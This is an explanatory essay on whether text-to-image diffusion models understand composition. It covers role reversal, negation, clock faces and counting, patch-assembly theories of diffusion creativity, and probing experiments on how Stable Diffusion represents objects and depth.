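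Acceptance rates varied widely around these averages. People accepted 87% of the images for a child touching a bowl but only 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. DALL·E 2 could also easily draw "a spoon in a cup" but not "a cup on a spoon". Conwell and Ullman conclude that even the good pictures of spoons in cups probably come from exposure to many such pictures rather than from a grasp of "in". These results support Marcus's suspicion about keyword matching much more strongly than four pictures of horses could. But random combinations often yield odd scenes, such as a box on a knife, so the study can't fully separate a failure to grasp "on" from a strong bias towards familiar arrangements.

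Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested DALL·E 2 on eight features of grammar, including word order. For "the dog is chasing the man" and "the man is chasing the dog", every picture contained a man and a dog, but it was unclear who was chasing whom. When the prompt described a man drinking water and a woman drinking orange juice, both people drank orange juice in all the pictures. By the age of three, English-speaking children use word order to work out who does what. Children can show this without drawing anything, so the comparison isn't exact.

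Leivada and colleagues suggest that such failures reflect a qualitative difference between human language processing and current AI, not just implementation details. But all three studies tested only DALL·E 2, which relied on CLIP. Marcus and colleagues mention a test in which CLIP did no better than chance at telling apart captions with the same words in a different order. The failures could therefore have come from CLIP, a replaceable component.

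### The Alexander bet

The blogger Scott Alexander thought so at the time. He guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of the errors, perhaps within months. A commenter called Vitor replied that such prompts require an internal model of the world, which these systems lacked, and in June 2022 the two bet $100. Alexander describes how the bet went in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

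They agreed on five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

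Alexander would win if the best generator could get three of the five prompts right by 1 June 2025. A prompt counted as right if at least one of ten images was correct in every detail.

| Date | Generator | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | evaluators at the data company Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 of 5 | Edwin Chen of Surge |
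| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander alone |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; the agreed judge, Gwern, confirmed the win |

Alexander had declared victory in September 2022, counting three passes, but the evaluators counted only one. In 2025, ChatGPT got all five prompts right on the first try, which left little to dispute. The prompts tested composition because each included a detail that a model could easily put in the wrong place. In 2022, models tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox.

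However, none of the five prompts swaps the usual roles in an action, as "a horse riding an astronaut" does, and all five had been public for three years. When Alexander tried a harder prompt, in which a fox in lipstick held a basketball and read a newspaper with a raven on his shoulder, ChatGPT still didn't get it quite right. He thinks its mistakes resemble those of a person trying to keep a long request in mind after hearing it once, though he admits he can't prove it.

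Marcus's own tests gave a less favourable picture. DALL·E 3 failed when he repeated the reversed prompt with a bowl of cherries added, a change he made to avoid a phrase that had already been widely discussed. Google's Gemini produced the scene after several rewordings, in one image out of three. Marcus's *Image generation* (2025) reported that the newer Imagen 4 failed in all four attempts to show a horse riding an astronaut. It also failed on a stack of coloured blocks that the original Imagen had got wrong. ChatGPT did better on some of his old prompts, but when he asked for a tree on top of a monkey, it drew a tree growing out of the monkey. That arguably fits the prompt, but ChatGPT conceded the mistake, and its next picture didn't fix it.

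The bet and Marcus's tests don't contradict each other. They used different prompts and mostly different generators. A later test by The Decoder showed that even the generator whose images won the bet had trouble with reversed roles.

### The reversed prompt on newer models

In December 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT image model matches Google's Nano Banana Pro* compared several generators on a scene of a horse riding an astronaut. The old GPT-4o image model failed. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro succeeded, and Flux 2 did much better than older models. ChatGPT Images 2.0 passed in April 2026, with and without its thinking mode, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*.

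The wording of the prompt limits what these results show. Besides the phrase itself, the prompt describes the astronaut as a living saddle, puts the horse "clearly on top", and states that "the HORSE is the rider and the ASTRONAUT is being ridden". Neyshabur gave Imagen this kind of help in 2022, and Marcus never denied that a generator could produce the scene with enough explanation. But the old GPT-4o model failed even with this help, so the newer models have improved at something.

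An example reported by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) comes closer to answering Marcus. In April 2026, someone asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for "a horse riding an astronaut, where the astronaut is riding a pelican", with the pelican riding a bicycle. The prompt added that they all just manage to balance on top of each other, but didn't otherwise explain who was on top of whom. The picture placed them all correctly and included a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS" that the user hadn't requested. This is only one picture, though, and people tend to post successful ones.

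OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested its stronger version and more than twenty other models on 801 prompts chosen for their difficulty. One group of prompts describes scenes that go against common sense, such as a football team celebrating its defeat. Images 2.5 met every requirement for 23.0% of these prompts, and Nano Banana Pro did so for 27.8%. An automatic procedure scored the images and agreed with human judges on 95% of the questions the judges checked.

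Hu and colleagues acknowledge that those percentages are a poor guide to how generators handle ordinary prompts. On GenEval, an older and easier benchmark, the best score rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. So current generators handle simple combinations most of the time, and fail mostly when a prompt has many requirements or goes against what pictures usually show.

### Negation, clock faces and counting

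Image generators still handle negation poorly. DALL·E 2 drew a woman with a handbag when Leivada and colleagues asked for a woman without one, and more recent generators make similar mistakes. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models with matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". A picture had to contain the cup to pass, so a model couldn't succeed by leaving it out. Nine of the eleven did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. For colour, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%.

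A model that ignored "non-red" and drew a cup would probably have scored higher, since most cups aren't red. The word "red" evidently brings the colour into the picture even when the prompt rules it out, which is much like the keyword matching that Marcus suspected. But the effect isn't uniform, since pictures matched statements about whether two things were near each other about equally often with and without a negation (43.2% against 45.8%).

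The commercial models in another study did better, but not well. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures generated from two prompts, one that includes something, such as a lamp on a desk, and one that excludes it. Image-recognition models estimated how clearly the lamp appeared in each picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score was the difference. A generator that always followed the prompts would score close to 1. Three open models scored at most 0.038, and the commercial models, GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, scored about 0.09.

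Part of this shortfall comes from the measure. Even when the prompt asked for the lamp, the estimates averaged only about 0.64, so the highest realistic score is well below 1. The types of error are more informative. The models almost never drew the thing only when told to leave it out, an error that would suggest they had misread the sentence. Much more often, in 8% to 19% of the pairs, the thing was clearly there in both pictures.

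Training data may explain much of this. People usually write captions about what a picture contains, not what is missing from it. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of research on composition, reports that about 0.4% of captions in one popular dataset and 2.5% in another contain an explicit negation. A network that has rarely seen "without" has had little chance to learn what it does. The text encoder doesn't seem to be the only obstacle. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave an old version of Stable Diffusion an encoder trained to handle negation, its overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

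Image generators often fail to draw clocks showing times other than 10:10, because watches in advertisements almost always show that time. Marcus complained in 2025 that Imagen 4 could hardly draw any other. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) had 52 models draw three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When he asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, written in digits, two thirds of the images from the 20 current models still had at least one wrong clock. When he added a drawing of the correct dial, about three quarters of the images were fully correct.

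This resembles the case of the horse and the astronaut, because the models can draw the clock but often don't when asked plainly. A model may fail to connect "2:35" with the right position of the hands, or it may make the connection and still fall back on the familiar picture. Cazzaniga also described the position of the hands in words. In a repeat of the experiment with twelve models, this worked no better than digits (50% against 54%), while the drawing raised the figure to 81%, but a drawing also gives the model something to copy. The tendency to fall back on the familiar picture is clear in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), where 48% of the clocks from Flux.2 and 47% of those from Nano Banana showed 10:10, even though the prompts asked for various times.

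Counting has improved more, at least for small numbers. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) tested models on the 48 hardest prompts from a collection of about 7,000 photograph descriptions. Google's Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3. Both lost points mainly for wrong counts and distorted shapes. Models still struggle with much larger numbers. On GenOlympiad's prompts about quantity and precision, which can call for 35 objects, Nano Banana Pro fully succeeded in only 17.1% of tasks.

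### Whether composition needs a new kind of model

Vatsa and colleagues argue that such failures arise because attention works with continuous weights, which makes it unsuited to exact rules such as "three" or "not". They also argue that larger models alone won't solve the problem, and that real compositionality will require fundamental advances rather than incremental changes. Their survey appeared in November 2025, but it mostly discusses older generators, such as DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion, the first Imagen and Parti.

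The most striking number in the survey by Vatsa and colleagues comes from a hypothetical example, introduced with "consider a scenario". In it, a model satisfies each of three kinds of requirement (a count, a spatial relation and a negation) 70% of the time. If the three were independent, the model would satisfy all of them about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The survey puts the "actual performance" at about 20% because the requirements interfere with one another, but both the 70% and the strength of the interference are assumptions. Other studies in the survey do report such interference, so the general point may hold even if the 20% figure is wrong.

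*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) provides stronger evidence against the pessimistic view. It compares a generator before and after extra training that rewarded correct pictures. The prompts asked for two objects in a certain arrangement, such as one to the left of the other. Before the extra training, the model drew both objects in 40% of its pictures, and 39% of those had the right arrangement. Afterwards, the figures were 96% and 98%.

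For 31 of the 100 prompts, the original model produced no correct arrangement in 32 attempts each, even though both objects appeared in 251 of the pictures. When given 128 attempts each, it arranged the objects correctly in 5% of the pictures that contained both. The trained model could not have reached 98% overall without learning to handle most of these prompts. So, at least for two objects, a generator can learn to follow the arrangement in a prompt without a new kind of model.

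This doesn't refute everything in the survey. Training with rewards is different from making a model larger, so Vatsa and colleagues may be right that size alone isn't enough. The same automatic checker also supplied the rewards and graded the results, which favours the trained model. And a prompt that puts one everyday object to the left of another doesn't contradict a strong learned pattern, as a horse on an astronaut's back does. Richer text input also helps. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), it raised the open generator Qwen-Image's score on scenes with several relations from 80.0 to 87.7. Composition seems to improve gradually with several kinds of ordinary engineering, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that current designs can't do it.

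### What a correct picture shows

A generator that only matches keywords can't tell "an astronaut riding a horse" from "a horse riding an astronaut". If a generator reliably draws both correctly, something in the system must be using the word order. But a generator can get the famous reversed prompt right in other ways.

One way for a generator to pass the test is to have learned in training which pictures go with the whole phrase, as if it were one long keyword. The phrase has circulated since 2022, often with pictures, and researchers now use it routinely. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), a study of how to get better images out of existing generators, includes it among its sample prompts, along with the one about Lincoln and Washington. After three years of publicity, it is hard to believe The Decoder's 2025 claim that models had "definitely" not seen such a scene in training.

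The picture with the pelican is less open to this objection, since the full combination was presumably new. But a pelican riding a bicycle is also a well-known test prompt, which Willison invented. The only new link was the astronaut riding the pelican, and that follows the usual pattern of a person riding an animal. The model still had to stack everything in the right order, with the astronaut both riding and carrying a rider. A list of keywords wouldn't specify that order, though a chain of four unfamiliar relations would be a harder test.

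A language model may also have done the difficult part. To get pictures of scenes with subject and object reversed, *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to turn each sentence into a detailed description that made the reversal clear. The description then went to Google's image generator. If the planning stage of a commercial product does the same, a user who types the plain phrase is unknowingly giving the image model something much like The Decoder's long prompt.

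Hu and colleagues found that when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the GenOlympiad prompts, the share of tasks in which Images 2.5 met every requirement rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. The gain was largest, from 6.5% to 55.8%, for prompts that require a calculation first, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. A language model can work out the numbers in advance and write them into the prompt. For spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, the share fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. Rewriting evidently helps when the language model can solve the problem in words, and much less when the difficulty is laying out the picture.

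Marcus originally asked whether the system understands the phrase. A language model inside the system is part of it, so for his question it hardly matters which part combines the words. It matters more for what the image generator itself has learned. On that question, the experiment by Spingarn and colleagues with stripped embeddings is more informative, because the open models they used combined many of the words themselves, without a hidden planning stage. How an image network turns a word such as "on" into positions is a separate question.

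A more convincing test than the horse and the astronaut would use many random pairs in both orders, such as a monkey riding an iguana and an iguana riding a monkey, with plain wording and every image counted. Conwell and Ullman's 75 prompts came close in 2022 but didn't systematically include both orders. Training data could hardly contain all the combinations, and success on both orders would rule out keyword matching. Researchers would also have to test a generator that doesn't use a language model to rewrite prompts, to find out whether the image network can do this by itself.

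## What "only patterns" would mean: pictures assembled from pieces of training images

Sceptics who say that a generator only arranges patterns seldom explain what the patterns are or how the generator arranges them. Marcus's account of keyword matching covers the words of the prompt but doesn't explain where the pixels come from. For one small class of image generators, though, the claim can be stated exactly. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) derived a formula that makes new pictures by combining small pieces of training pictures. The formula needs no training, yet it closely predicts the pictures that certain trained networks produce.

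### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

Because a diffusion model trains on a finite number of pictures, researchers can calculate that a network with the lowest possible error on its training task could only reproduce those pictures.

Let z be the noisy picture, x₁, x₂ and so on the training pictures, and a a number that falls from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure noise. Adding noise also fades the picture, so xᵢ enters the mixture as √a·xᵢ, and the noise has variance 1 − a. At each step, the ideal network would push the noisy picture in the direction

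s(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (√a·xᵢ − z) / (1 − a)

Researchers call this direction the score. It carries the same information as the estimate of the noise, with the sign reversed and on a different scale. The term √a·xᵢ − z points from the current picture to the faded training picture. The sum runs over the whole training set, so every training picture pulls on z, and dividing by 1 − a makes the pull stronger as the noise declines. The weight wᵢ sets each picture's share of the pull:

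wᵢ = exp(−‖z − √a·xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − √a·xⱼ‖² / 2(1 − a))

This weight is the probability that z is a noisy version of xᵢ and not of another training picture. It is high when z is close to √a·xᵢ, and the weights add up to one.

Suppose there are only two training pictures, and the squared distance from z to one is 2 less than to the other. The nearer picture gets 88% of the weight when the noise variance is 0.5, and more than 99.99% when the variance has fallen to 0.1. The gap also tends to grow as z moves towards the nearer picture, which raises that picture's weight further and strengthens its pull until z ends exactly on it.

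Real generators sometimes reproduce a training picture, but usually they don't. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) took photographs from outside the training set, added a little noise and applied a single denoising step. A trained network returned an image much like the original photograph, while the ideal formula returned the nearest training picture.

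So a diffusion model produces new pictures only because it falls short of the ideal. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025) quotes the physicist Giulio Biroli: "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize." This leaves the question of why falling short produces sensible pictures rather than a mess.

### Two limits that lead to new pictures

Kamb and Ganguli looked for the answer in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, at every position in a picture. This design limits the network in two ways. Its output for a pixel depends only on a window around that pixel, a property called locality. It also has translation equivariance, which means that it treats a patch the same way wherever the patch lies, so if the input shifts, the output shifts with it.

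They then calculated the best score that a network with these limits could achieve. With equivariance alone, it could produce only shifted copies of its training pictures. Locality makes the larger difference. The formula keeps its form, but for each pixel p it compares patches instead of whole pictures:

s(z, p) = Σₖ wₖ · (√a·cₖ − z(p)) / (1 − a)

Here k runs over every patch of the right size in the training set, cₖ is the pixel at the centre of patch k, and wₖ depends on how closely the surroundings of p resemble patch k. Each pixel therefore has its own set of weights. Two pixels far apart don't affect each other's calculation, so they can draw on patches from different training pictures.

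A toy example with two training pictures, a brown horse on a beach and a white horse in a wood, shows how many new pictures this can produce. Each training picture is divided into quarters. If each quarter of a new picture develops independently and keeps its place, it can come from either training picture. That allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 pictures, the two originals and 14 new ones. If the quarters can also move, as equivariance permits, each place can take any of the eight quarters, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 pictures.

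Real patches overlap, so neighbouring pixels have to be consistent with each other. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process converges, each pixel ends up equal to the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. They illustrate this with a training set of one all-black and one all-white picture and windows of 3 by 3 pixels. Each pixel in a finished picture then has the majority colour in its window. A picture that is half black and half white meets this condition, as do many blotchy ones. A single black dot on white doesn't, because eight of the nine pixels in its window are white.

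Producing pictures that are not in the training data doesn't prove that a generator understands something, though people sometimes argue that it does. The blotches are new, yet a network needs only narrow windows to produce them.

### How well the formula predicts real networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, ResNets and U-Nets, on four standard collections of tiny pictures. They gave each network and the formula the same 100 samples of starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. The table gives the median r², a measure of agreement where 1 is a perfect match. The first four rows are for the ResNets, which the theory fits best.

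| Training pictures | Patch formula | Ideal copying formula |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR10, with a U-Net that has attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The theory predicts individual pictures, which is much harder than predicting what the pictures are like on average. But it doesn't predict the size of the patches. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure that on the trained networks, and it shrinks during generation, from wide windows at the start to 3 by 3 pixels at the end.

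The shrinking windows explain the extra limbs and fingers that image generators are known for. The networks trained on clothes produced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same malformed clothes from the same noise. In the last 30% of the process, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so a patch at the bottom of the picture may turn into a trouser leg even if there are already two legs elsewhere. According to Quanta Magazine, Kamb had suspected something like this because embryos, which also develop through local signals between cells without an overall plan, occasionally grow extra fingers.

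Position matters more for faces. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every CelebA picture, and a U-Net's window can cover the whole picture, so its output for each pixel can depend on where that pixel lies. A version of the formula in which patches stay in place predicted the U-Net's faces better (0.90) than the version in which they can move (0.85).

Patches are enough for some purposes. *Efficient and Training Free Single Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a patch formula to produce variations on a single picture, and these are as good as or better than those from a model that takes eight hours to train.

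This is about as strong as evidence for the sceptic's view could be. One can predict the three-legged trousers from the training pixels and a window size, without mentioning legs or trousers. But the result doesn't show how the network computes its pictures. The network doesn't contain a list of patches, and a formula that predicts its output doesn't by itself rule out that it represents something internally.

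### Attention, prompts and larger networks

None of these networks takes a prompt, though some take a label such as "shirt", and the pictures are about 30 pixels across. Most current generators use self-attention, which lets distant regions of a picture exchange information, violating the assumption of locality.

For this reason, Kamb and Ganguli also tried their formula on a published U-Net with self-attention, and the agreement fell to 0.77. Some of the network's pictures were incoherent and looked much like the formula's, while others were coherent and looked quite different. In the largest group, the network seemed to have made a recognisable object from the formula's patchwork, often by cutting out a foreground shape and smoothing the background. In *Origins of Creativity in Attention-Based Diffusion Models*, Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to a convolutional network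 with a single, final self-attention layer. They predicted that this layer would arrange local features consistently across the whole picture, and found that it did so on a dataset made for the purpose.

Lukoianov and colleagues found a weaker fit on CIFAR10, with an r² of 0.30 between Kamb and Ganguli's formula and a different convolutional network. Their own formula reached 0.59 against the same network, and a second network with the same design and training pictures but a different random start reached 0.85. They used a version of r² that can fall below zero, and their network was different too, so 0.30 and 0.95 aren't directly comparable. Still, the two trained networks' outputs have a good deal in common that the patch formula doesn't predict.

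Lukoianov and colleagues also argue that locality comes from the training pictures rather than the network's design. They found nearly the same windows in a diffusion transformer, whose design lets every part of a picture draw on every other part. In natural photographs, nearby pixels resemble each other and distant ones mostly don't, so a network learns to rely on the neighbourhood even when its design doesn't require it to. To test this, they added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every training picture. A network trained on these pictures relied on pixels all along the W, however far apart they were. In a network trained on centred portraits, the output near one eye depended on the other eye.

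If they are right, the network learns narrow windows from its training pictures, and learns wider ones when distant parts of those pictures are related. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) takes a middle position and attributes the new pictures to an interaction between the network's design and the data.

Less is known about generators that take prompts. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion still makes coherent pictures when each self-attention layer is limited to a window of 13 by 13 cells. This suggests much of its computation is local. But some layers work on coarse grids hardly larger than that window, so distant regions of the picture can still affect each other there.

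Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, found that locality can even enable a network to combine things correctly. She trained networks on simple computer-made scenes with one to three objects, told them where to place the objects, and then asked for more. One network, in which each region depended mostly on nearby pixels and on the instruction for that spot, managed up to seven. Another failed beyond two, but when Bradley rebuilt it so that each region could use only nearby information, it managed nine. The network could fill a scene more crowded than any it had seen, apparently because distant regions did not affect each other.

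Bradley found the same reliance on nearby pixels in SDXL, a full-size generator. But when she asked for a photograph of a horse with a dog to its left and a cat to its right, each word influenced all parts of the picture about equally, and SDXL rarely placed all three animals correctly. The network's internal activity for animals, foods and art styles was somewhat separate, which might help SDXL combine them. She calls it an open question whether local mechanisms explain how real generators combine ideas.

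Theories of this kind now also cover pictures made of tokens. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, studied diffusion models whose noise replaces tokens at random and derived a similar patch formula, in which the weights depend on how many tokens differ. The formula's top prediction matched the trained network's 92% of the time with a vocabulary of eight tokens and 3 by 3 windows, and 82% of the time with 7 by 7 windows.

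Assembly from stored pieces accounts well for small windows, but less well as the windows approach the size of an object, because the training set contains nothing similar to most large patches. There are 8⁹, or about 134 million, possible patches of 3 by 3 tokens, but more than 10⁴⁴ of 7 by 7, and the training set had 5,000 pictures. The problem is worse for models whose noise hides tokens completely. The exact formula then uses only training patches that match every visible token, so it has no output when none match, while the trained network still produces one. Bechara and colleagues had to fit an extra number to each network to imitate this.

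### Heidegger and the three-legged trousers

The philosopher Martin Heidegger held that people first encounter things through their use. A hammer is for hammering, and it belongs to a world of nails, houses and people who need shelter. He called humans "world-forming", and Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, argues that machines have no world in this sense. Kamb and Ganguli's theory is one of his main pieces of evidence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

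1. Diffusion models make new pictures by recombining fragments of old ones.
2. They draw trousers with three legs because they have no grasp of trousers as something for a two-legged body to wear.
3. Attention doesn't replace the recombination, since pictures from the network with attention still agree with the patch formula at 0.77.
4. So more data or larger networks will not, in principle, remove the deficiency.

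The three-legged trousers are fair evidence that the network had no grasp of what trousers are for, since nobody who did would draw a third leg by mistake. But the width of the windows is enough to explain the error. A network with wider windows could learn from photographs alone that trousers have two legs, without learning anything about walking. Shakeri could accept this, because he says elsewhere that his philosophical account isn't meant to compete with causal explanations. But then his claim about larger models has to rest on Heidegger, and the patch theory gives it little support.

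The figure of 0.77 is weak support for premise 3, because a method can closely match a network's pictures without assembling patches. The patch formula and the network start from the same noise, which by itself makes their pictures somewhat alike, and even the ideal copying formula reached 0.48. Lukoianov and colleagues also tested a Wiener filter, a classical method that uses only the average correlations between pixels and doesn't assemble patches. On faces it scored 0.82, slightly better than the patch formula's 0.80.

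Premise 1 also goes beyond the evidence. Kamb and Ganguli limit their explanation to convolutional networks and leave the role of attention to future work. Biroli told Quanta Magazine that the theory is an important part of the story but "not the whole story". *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that pictures and texts from diffusion models trained on few examples are coherent only over short distances, and that this distance grows with more training or more examples. This suggests that errors like the third leg become rarer, though it doesn't connect a network to the world.

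### Which patterns leave room for meaning

The claim that a generator "only arranges patterns" can mean several things, and each rules out something different. If it means that the generator copies its training pictures, it is mostly false. When a generator does copy, the result can still be about something, as a photocopy is, but the generator doesn't need to represent the scene to produce it.

The claim that a generator stitches together small patches is close to true of the convolutional networks that Kamb and Ganguli studied. The result can still be a picture of trousers, at least if the training data can supply the content, as Lederman and Mahowald's account suggests. But if the output for one trouser leg depends only on the five pixels around it, no representation of the number of legs can affect it at that step. Such a representation could affect the output at the early steps, when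 the windows are wide.

"Patterns" can also cover regularities of any size, such as matching eyes in a portrait or riders sitting on top of horses. Every generator surely depends on these, but it could also represent the scene internally. A network might predict distant parts of a picture best by tracking how far away things are, and some experiments have found signs of depth and objects inside Stable Diffusion. The sceptic can point to the faint W, which the network learned to use just as it learned to use the eyes in portraits, although the letter meant nothing there. That shows that the training task doesn't favour meaningful regularities over meaningless ones, but not that the meaningful ones are absent.

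In its widest sense, "patterns" could describe human thought too. *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models* (2026) uses "patternism" in line with theories that intelligence consists of detecting, abstracting and transforming patterns. The computer scientist Benjamin Hoover told Quanta Magazine that people also assemble things from what they have seen, heard and dreamed. If that is right, someone who draws a horse from memory is arranging patterns too, and the sceptic has to say what the person has that the model lacks.

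## Whether an image generator represents the scene it draws

In one online argument about whether an image generator keeps track of a whole scene, one side believed that the network turns the prompt into an internal three-dimensional scene and then converts that scene into a flat picture. A sceptic thought it would be almost a miracle for a network to learn to do this by itself, and expected it to learn at best a set of makeshift tricks that gave poor results, like someone pasting pieces of different photographs together in Photoshop.

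The believer's main reason was an argument about economy, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A network has a limited number of adjustable numbers, so it can't store a separate solution for every possible picture.
2. Rules of geometry, such as that distant things look smaller, take up less room than a list of cases.
3. Training finds the more economical solution.
4. So a well-trained generator contains something like the rules of geometry.

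The believer compared training to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Premise 2 is true but leaves out solutions that are neither rules of geometry nor complete lists, such as stitching small patches together, which produces endless new pictures without any geometry.

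Premise 3 is the weakest. Training lowers the network's error but doesn't search for the shortest program. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that such training tends to produce representations that are "fractured", meaning that the network handles one regularity in several disconnected places, and "entangled", meaning that changes to one behaviour disturb others that should be independent of it. If so, a generator could get most pictures right with many partial versions of a rule and no general one. The argument from economy is a good reason to look for geometry inside a generator, but it can't show that the geometry is there.

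### Probes and interventions

At every step of a generation, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for each cell of the grid. Researchers call these numbers the network's activity. To find out whether the activity carries information about distance, they train a probe to predict the distance of each part of the picture from it. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

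predicted depth of a cell = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the numbers for that cell, often more than a thousand, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights that the probe learns. The probe uses the same weights for every cell and can't compare a cell with its neighbours. It is too simple to work out depth from the look of a scene, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to find depth.

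A probe can still mislead because, with a thousand numbers to choose from, it may pick up a correlation that has little to do with what the network learned. Researchers check for this by testing the probe on new pictures and by training a second probe on a network with random weights instead of trained ones.

The network may also never use the information that the probe finds. The sound of a car's engine reveals how fast the car is going, but playing a recording of a faster engine won't speed up the car. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers pause the network partway through, change its activity until the probe gives a different reading, and then let it continue. If the picture changes to match the new reading, the network was using the information.

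### Objects and depth in Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues used both methods on Stable Diffusion, which was trained without depth labels. They generated 1,000 pictures and discarded those that were offensive, visibly corrupted, without depth (such as black-and-white comic art) or without a recognisable main object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 to train the probes and 371 to test them.

The scenes in these pictures don't exist, so nobody could measure the true distances. Chen and colleagues used two existing networks to produce the labels. TRACER outlined the most prominent object in each finished picture, and MiDaS estimated how far away each part was relative to the rest.

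They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 85 pixels score 0.85. They scored depth with the root mean squared error, where lower is better. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion, for the autoencoder that compresses and restores its pictures, and for an untrained copy of the network.

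| Source of the activity | Main object (Dice) | Depth (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, step 5 of 15 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Untrained network, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The figures for the untrained network suggest that the probes found something learned in training. The autoencoder's figures help show whether the same information was easy to read from the compressed picture itself. It partly was for the main object once the picture was finished, but for depth the autoencoder did little better than the untrained network.

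The information also appeared early. A probe could outline the main object at the second step and the layout of a hotel room at the fifth, when a person would see little but noise in the unfinished picture. MiDaS could not make out the room until step 11. The comparison slightly favors the probe, because MiDaS was built for clear photographs, whereas Stable Diffusion had learned from noisy pictures and also had the prompt. But it shows that the network settles the rough layout long before the details.

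Depth was easier to read from the self-attention layers than from the convolutional layers. The convolutional layers improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 by 8 cells, which let a small filter cover much of the picture. This fits the patch theory's weaker results for networks with attention.

One objection is that TRACER and MiDaS, which supply the labels, make mistakes, and a probe trained on their output learns to reproduce those mistakes. If MiDaS tends to label the bottom of a picture as near, a probe can score well by doing the same. Comparing against the untrained network only partly answers this objection, because training could have taught Stable Diffusion the same shortcuts.

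### Moving an object from the inside

To find out whether Stable Diffusion uses this information, Chen and colleagues moved the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels, horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same and adjusted the activity during the first five steps until the probe's output showed the object in its new place. They then used TRACER to outline the main object in the resulting picture and compared this outline with the moved one.

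Over 1,855 attempts, the median Dice score was 0.69. It would have been 0.46 had the object not moved, because the old and new outlines partly overlap. Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with different outlines to make a series of pictures in which a motorbike moves across the scene. Changes at later steps couldn't move the object effectively, which again suggests that the network sets the layout early.

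A similar intervention on depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Chen and colleagues take this to confirm that the depth representation has a causal role. But they shifted the whole depth map across the picture, which doesn't make anything nearer or farther away. A network that represented only where objects go in the two-dimensional image might respond in the same way.

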